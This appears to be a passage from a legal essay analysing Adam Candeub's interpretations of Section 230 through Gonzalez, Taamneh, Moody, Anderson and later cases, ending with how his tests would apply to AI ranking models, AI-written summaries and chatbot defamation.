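Libel is the simplest case for the publishing-element reading. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant published the statement, so (c)(1) protects Facebook when one user libels another. Yet in his Federalist Society post, Candeub objected to courts protecting Facebook even if it maliciously put the libelous post at the top of everyone's newsfeed. The publishing-element reading alone would not make Facebook liable there, because publication is still an element of the claim and a user still wrote the post. Candeub would also have to argue that promoting the post was Facebook's own speech, or that (c)(1) does not protect those who knowingly distribute a libel.

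Fraud is harder to classify. In his essay after the argument, Candeub listed "fraudulent representation" with libel and criminal threats among the claims Section 230 bars, but a few paragraphs later he listed "fraud" among the claims it permits. He probably had different speakers in mind. If a user lies to a buyer, (c)(1) prevents the buyer from suing the platform as the speaker of the lie. If the platform lies to users about its own moderation policy, a user who sues is suing over the platform's own words. The elements of fraud are the same in both cases, so the result depends on who made the statement.

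Discrimination claims usually do not require publication. Someone who alleges that a platform closed his account because of his religion has to prove how the platform treated him and why. One exception is the Fair Housing Act's ban on publishing discriminatory housing advertisements. Under Candeub's reading, a platform would be immune from a claim under that ban over a user's advertisement but could still be liable for refusing to serve the user.

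Candeub's reading has the largest consequences for aiding and abetting claims. He wrote that (c)(1) does not bar a claim for aiding and abetting sexual assault, because being a publisher is not an element of that claim. He did not say the same about terrorism, but it seems to follow. Publication is not among the three things a plaintiff must prove under *Halberstam*, so (c)(1) would not bar the Gonzalez family's claim even if YouTube's recommendations were entirely users' speech. It also would not bar a claim that YouTube had helped ISIS simply by hosting its videos.

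It is unclear whether Candeub would accept this inference. The brief says that if the recommendations come from others, Google "enjoys immunity as a distributor of others' content," and it makes no exception for terrorism claims. It also asks for evidence about how the algorithms work, which a court would not need to decide the Section 230 defense if (c)(1) never applied to aiding and abetting. Candeub's Yale post fits the inference better. It says that if recommendations are users' speech, (c)(1) protects Google in causes of action "such as defamation," and it attributes any wider protection to the lower courts.

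The main practical objection is that plaintiffs could avoid (c)(1) by choosing a different claim. Zeran himself sued for negligence, which does not have publication as an element, and Wilkinson treated the suit as a defamation case under another name. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit said courts should ask whether the duty the defendant allegedly violated comes from its role as a publisher, whatever the claim is called. It barred a claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove fake profiles of the plaintiff, but allowed one based on Yahoo's promise to remove them. This approach would preserve many of the contract claims Candeub cares about without letting every libel victim avoid (c)(1) by suing for negligence.

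In 2018, Congress added an exception to Section 230 for certain civil suits over sex trafficking. This also creates some difficulty for Candeub, because those suits generally do not require proof of publication, so on his reading most of them needed no exception. He could reply that Congress was correcting the courts, since it called the change a "clarification" and said that Section 230 was never meant to protect websites that facilitate trafficking.

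### The argument from "pick" and "choose"

The strongest opposing brief came from nineteen internet law scholars and commentators, including Volokh, who was also one of its lawyers, as he wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amicus Brief as to § 230(c)(1) in Gonzalez v. Google*. This does not contradict his article with Candeub because, as he noted at the top of his post, that article was about removing material and *Gonzalez* was about providing access to it.

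Volokh considered the definition of "access software provider" the key to the case. Access software providers are among the interactive computer services that (c)(1) protects, and their definition includes the words "pick, choose" and "organize", so the scholars concluded that the text expressly covers automated recommendations. Their conclusion makes a good deal of sense, since it would be odd for Congress to protect a company because its software picks content for users and then withdraw the protection whenever the software does so.

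The scholars' second argument drew on the common law of libel. In the Yale post, Candeub had argued that (c)(1) protects platforms only as primary publishers or speakers, so a platform could still be liable as a distributor, like a bookshop that knows a book is libelous. The scholars replied that the common law held distributors liable only when it allowed courts to treat them as publishers, so if (c)(1) forbids that treatment, no separate distributor liability remains.

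Candeub first responded that the definition determines only who can claim protection. The scholars therefore cannot win on the definition alone. He added that "access software provider" came from the fight over online pornography and referred to tools that help consumers reach and filter the internet. That history may explain why the term is in the statute, but the words "pick" and "choose" are not limited to pornography.

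His second response relied on Section 274 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in the same 1996 law as Section 230. Section 274 defines "electronic publishing" as the "dissemination, provision, publication, or sale" of news, entertainment and similar information. Candeub reasoned that because "publication" appears beside "dissemination" and "provision," it must mean something narrower than either. A "publisher" in Section 230(c)(1) would then be a primary publisher, and the provision would not protect a platform's decisions about how to disseminate users' posts.

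The definition is not strictly confined to Section 274, because it lacks the phrase "As used in this section," which begins the other definitions there. Candeub also linked it to Section 230, which defines an interactive computer service to include any "information service," a term the Communications Act defines to include electronic publishing. But this link has the same flaw he found in the scholars' argument, since it helps determine which companies count as interactive computer services and does not define "publisher."

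The breadth of the wording also weakens Candeub's argument. Section 274 defines a phrase that (c)(1) does not use, and if the definition bears on who is a publisher, the word "dissemination" probably favors Google. Legal lists often contain overlapping terms, as this one does with "provision" and "sale".

Section 274 also had a narrow purpose. It restricted electronic publishing by the regional telephone companies created in the breakup of AT&T, and its rules stopped applying to new conduct in February 2000. Candeub wrote that electronic publishing is "what Google and social media platforms do," and electronic mail was one of his examples. But the statute expressly excludes electronic mail and "full motion video entertainment on demand," a category that includes much of YouTube.

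Even without Section 274, Candeub has a reasonable case that (c)(1) does not protect everything a platform does with users' posts, but he has not shown that recommending a post is different from publishing it. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that also filed a brief, took a position between his and the editorial-function reading. It said Section 230 protects "publishing, but only publishing," and so does not permit platforms to surveil their users or sell dangerous products. It still thought the statute protected YouTube.

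## How did Candeub respond to the Court's silence, and what do his tests mean for AI-driven curation?

In his essay the week after the arguments, Candeub wrote that the Section 230 issue might well "wait for another day," because the *Taamneh* hearing had gone badly for the families and both sides agreed its result would govern *Gonzalez*. He called the families' theory "strained if not facially absurd," because he took them to be saying that the attackers would never have become violent radicals without YouTube's recommendations.

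That description overstated what the plaintiffs had to prove. An aiding-and-abetting plaintiff must show that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help, but need not show that the attack would never have happened without it. Candeub was right about the case's weak point, though, because the Court found almost nothing connecting the platforms' conduct to the nightclub shooting.

He also discussed the argument on a podcast with three other specialists. Baker (2023), in *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, reported that all of them thought the Gonzalez family would probably lose and that none shared Baker's prediction that Google's broad immunity claim would fail too. The panel expected the Court to find some way to nudge lower courts toward a narrower immunity, even one with little basis in the statute's wording. Baker gave this as the general view, so it is unclear how far Candeub agreed. The three-page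 opinion in *Gonzalez* did not encourage lower courts to narrow the immunity.

Candeub was harshest about leaving the problem to Congress, which he said "seems cowardly." He argued that courts had created the broad immunity and that Congress had considered hundreds of Section 230 proposals over a decade without enacting any. He overlooks the sex-trafficking exception of 2018. Congress has also since passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In Tech Policy Press's transcript of a Senate hearing on Section 230, a sponsor points out that the act leaves Section 230 unamended but requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones.

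In May 2023, the justices found that the complaint probably failed regardless of how they read Section 230. Courts ordinarily avoid deciding more than a case requires, so the charge of cowardice does not really fit.

Candeub may never have published a direct response to the rulings. The long list of writings and talks he submitted to the Senate in 2026 contains no title about them, but McNeil (2026), in *DOJ nominee failed to disclose 100+ items*, reported that the list left out more than a hundred items. His clearest known response is a brief he filed eight months after the rulings, in which he used *Taamneh* in a new way.

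### From terrorism law to common carriage

In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws restricting how large platforms moderate what users post. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, argued that the laws violated the companies' First Amendment right to decide what to publish. The states replied that they could regulate platforms much as they regulate common carriers.

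Candeub had been on the losing side of a similar dispute. According to his Senate questionnaire, he represented Meghan Murphy, a journalist whom Twitter had permanently banned, in her appeal over breach of contract and related claims. A California appeals court held in 2021 that Section 230 barred those claims. In his 2023 essay, he warned that a broad ruling for Google would preempt the Texas and Florida laws as well. The Court's silence therefore helped him in one respect, because the states could defend those laws without facing a new, adverse Supreme Court precedent on Section 230.

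On January 19, 2024, Candeub and Adam MacLeod, another legal scholar, filed an amicus brief supporting the two states. They relied on the Court's conclusion in *Taamneh* that the relatives had alleged little more than "passive nonfeasance," meaning a failure to act. They argued that platforms that are passive toward users' posts cannot also claim those posts as their own expression to defeat a common-carrier law.

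Other language in *Taamneh* helps their argument. Justice Thomas wrote that the platforms appeared to "transmit most content without inspecting it" and compared them to telephone companies. It does seem unfair for a company to deny responsibility for its feed when a victim sues and then call the feed its own speech when a legislature regulates it.

A company can be passive for one legal purpose and expressive for another. A bookseller who has not read a book usually lacks the knowledge needed for liability over its contents, yet the First Amendment still protects the choice to stock it. In *Taamneh*, the Court considered whether the companies had culpably helped with a particular attack, not whether arranging a feed is expressive.

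The inference has another gap, which I think matters more than the difference between tort law and constitutional law.

*Taamneh* dealt with posts that platforms had left up, while the Texas and Florida laws limited platforms' power to take posts down or make them harder to find. A platform that ignores most of what users upload may still make deliberate choices about the posts it removes.

### What *Moody* did to the argument

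The Supreme Court decided the two cases together as *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. It vacated both appellate rulings because neither court had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. Justice Kagan also gave guidance on the feeds at the center of the dispute, writing for a majority of five on this point that a platform makes expressive choices when it applies its own content standards to decide which posts to display and how to order them.

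Kagan's opinion is hard to reconcile with Candeub and MacLeod's argument. She wrote, relying partly on *Hurley*, the Boston parade case, that it made no significant First Amendment difference that platforms "happily convey the lion's share of posts submitted to them." On this reasoning, a platform that is indifferent to most posts is still protected for the choices it does make.

*Moody* did not entirely rule out Candeub's approach. Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dismissed the majority's discussion of feeds as nonbinding. The majority said that the laws might raise different questions when applied to other services, such as direct messages and email. The telephone analogy fits those services much better, since someone who sends a private message usually expects the company to deliver it without judging it.

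Kagan also set aside feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online," without regard to any independent content standards. Candeub's *Gonzalez* brief similarly distinguished algorithms that respond to users from those that apply the company's own judgment. But Kagan's exception may be narrow in practice, because large platforms generally combine behavioral ranking with rules against spam, nudity or harassment, and a feed that enforces such rules does not respond "solely" to behavior.

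Justice Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but also wrote a concurrence about automation, which no other justice joined. She wondered whether the First Amendment analysis would change if an algorithm just showed each user whatever it predicted the user would like. She also asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice about which posts are removed when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a large language model decides what is hateful. She did not answer. Her concern is close to Candeub's particularized-message test, which depends on what someone intended to communicate.

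### *Anderson* turns the argument around

Eight weeks after *Moody*, the Third Circuit used it to narrow Section 230 in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. Her mother alleged that TikTok's algorithm had put a video of the challenge on Nylah's For You page, the app's personalized feed. The court reasoned that if curating a feed is the platform's own expression under *Moody*, the recommendation is also the platform's own speech under Section 230, so (c)(1) does not protect it.

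The court said in a footnote that the result might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it. Candeub's brief had also suggested that it matters whether users ask for recommendations.

The *Anderson* court moved rather quickly past the question the Supreme Court had reserved in *Moody*. It said that TikTok's algorithm did not depend solely on a user's online inputs, because it also considered age, other demographics and metadata. But these are facts about the user rather than content standards of the kind Kagan had in mind, so the Court in *Moody* arguably did not decide whether such a feed is expressive.

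Candeub's tests lead to different results on these facts. TikTok would probably lose immunity under the *Gonzalez* brief because it chose the criteria for the feed. It would probably keep immunity under the essay's test, since a personalized video feed conveys little more than "you might like this." Under his publishing-element reading, however, the mother's negligence and product-liability claims could still proceed because neither requires proof of publication.

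*Anderson* depends on the premise that curated feeds are the platform's expression, a premise Candeub had urged the Supreme Court to reject seven months earlier. If the states had won on that point in *Moody*, they could have regulated platforms more freely, but Anderson's mother would have needed another way around Section 230. Judge Paul Matey offered one in a partial dissent. He would have shielded TikTok from liability for merely hosting the video but not for knowingly distributing and recommending it. That position is closer to Candeub's view that (c)(1) leaves distributor liability intact.

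### The courts remain divided

Other courts have declined to follow *Anderson*. In *M.P. v. Meta*, a 2025 case over the Charleston massacre, the Fourth Circuit reasoned that sorting and arranging posts is part of publishing them. The plaintiff had sued for negligence and product liability. Neither claim has publishing as an element, so Candeub's reading of Section 230(c)(1) would have let both proceed. The court instead looked at the conduct she was suing over, Facebook's handling of other people's posts.

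A New York appeals court went further in *Patterson v. Meta*. Survivors and relatives of people killed in the 2022 Buffalo supermarket shooting alleged that addictive recommendation systems had helped radicalize the gunman. In July 2025, the court voted three to two to dismiss the claims against the social media companies. The majority held that Section 230 protected the recommendations if they were users' speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if they were the platforms' speech. It accepted that this was a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the companies' favor.

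Together, Candeub's views offer a way out of that dilemma. If a feed conveys no particular message, it is not the platform's speech, so the First Amendment defense is weak. If (c)(1) bars only claims with publication as an element, it does not bar a negligence suit. Both steps are contestable, the first because of *Moody* and the second because most courts read (c)(1) more broadly. The plaintiffs appealed, and in August 2026 TechFreedom (2026) filed an amicus brief that cites both Google's and the Justice Department's briefs in *Gonzalez*.

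Plaintiffs have had more success with claims about how platforms keep people using them. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction. Testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the plaintiff's lawyers had shown the jury internal documents about what executives knew. Candeub wanted this kind of evidence in *Gonzalez*, and it reached a jury here only because the companies' early attempts to end the suit had failed.

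A claim about endless scrolling or late-night notifications is easier to separate from users' posts than a claim about a recommended video, but the distinction is not always clear. In 2023, the federal judge handling a large group of similar suits allowed claims over weak parental controls but held that Section 230 barred claims over the use of algorithms to promote addictive engagement. The jury verdict in the Los Angeles case does not settle that disagreement because it does not bind other courts.

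### What Candeub has said about AI

Candeub has spoken about AI and algorithms several times since *Moody*. His Senate list includes a January 2025 panel called "Regulation of Algorithms" and a Daily Caller interview from the same year, "Regulating AI: The Risks and Benefits Explained." In February 2026, he took part in a debate on "Section 230 in the Algorithmic Age" at a banquet for the Federalist Society's Michigan chapters, according to the Society's *Arthur N. Rupe Debate* page. The titles do not indicate who he thinks is responsible for text that an AI system writes, so applying his tests to AI requires inference.

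His record at the FCC offers little help, because none of the six commission cases he listed among his most significant litigation concerns Section 230. Those cases cover subjects such as location-data fines and Chinese surveillance equipment. In 2020, when Candeub was a senior official at the Commerce Department, the department asked the FCC to interpret the statute. An FCC interpretation would carry less weight today, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

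### A ranking model that nobody wrote by hand

Many feeds now depend on a model trained on records of what people watched, skipped and shared. Engineers choose what the model predicts, such as the chance that a viewer will finish a video. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights until its predictions fit the records. The feed then favors the items with the highest scores.

The distinction in Candeub's brief is as hard to apply to AI-driven curation as to ranking by clicks, because the company chooses the goal, the training data and any later adjustments. Discovery could uncover those choices, but it might not give a readable explanation of why one video outranked another. A court would probably also need experiments, such as tests with pairs of posts that differ only in political slant.

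Suppose the experiments show that the model ranks posts from one political camp lower because users in the training data often hid them. No one at the company intended this. Under the essay's test, the ranking is not the company's speech, even if viewers notice the slant and assume it is deliberate. The result under the brief's test is less clear, particularly if the company discovers the slant and leaves the model alone, because it has then chosen to keep the slant.

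A company can also give a language model written instructions, such as "prefer constructive posts," and have it score each item, which looks more like an editorial policy. The instruction is plainly an internal criterion, so the brief's test would favor treating the curation as the company's own speech. The essay's test would still require a message that viewers are likely to understand, and there may be none if the company keeps the instruction secret. Barrett's question also remains, because the company chose the word "constructive" but the model's scores determined what it meant in each case.

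### Summaries and chatbot answers

An AI-written summary of users' posts is harder to describe as mere arrangement. Suppose one customer writes that a restaurant gave her food poisoning, and the platform's summary says that "several customers" fell ill. The platform's system added the false claim that other customers got sick. Under the brief, this should count as development, even though the customer supplied most of the facts.

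An accurate summary is a closer case. If the customer's story was false and the summary repeats it faithfully, the harmful claim came from her. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held Google immune for an automated search snippet that placed a man's name next to the words "indecency with a child," which came from a different case in the same list. But Google had only shortened existing text, whereas a language model writes new sentences, and it is difficult to say how much rewording a court should allow before the information is no longer the user's.

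The particularized-message test is meant to determine whether conduct resembles speech, so it is not much use for a written summary, which already consists of words. A court instead needs to know who created those words.

A larger problem with the essay is that Candeub treats content as either the platform's speech or users' speech. That works for a feed, where a user wrote every post, but not for chatbot answers, which no person wrote. A company does not know in advance what its chatbot will tell a particular user, so it could argue that it never intended to convey the message in any given answer. Under a literal reading of Candeub's test, the answer might then not be the company's speech. But when a chatbot invents an accusation, there may be no other content provider, and in that case Section 230(c)(1) does not apply.

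The brief handles this better because its test depends on the creation and development of content. The user's question does not change the result much, since asking a chatbot whether a neighbor has a criminal record does not make the user the author of a false reply. However, a user who asks it to repeat a defamatory sentence word for word has supplied the information. Justice Gorsuch suggested at the *Gonzalez* argument that AI-generated poetry or polemics go beyond picking and choosing content and so fall outside the statute's protection.

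Losing Section 230 would not make a chatbot company liable for every mistake. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI under ordinary libel law, partly because the journalist did not believe the answer and the company had warned users about errors.
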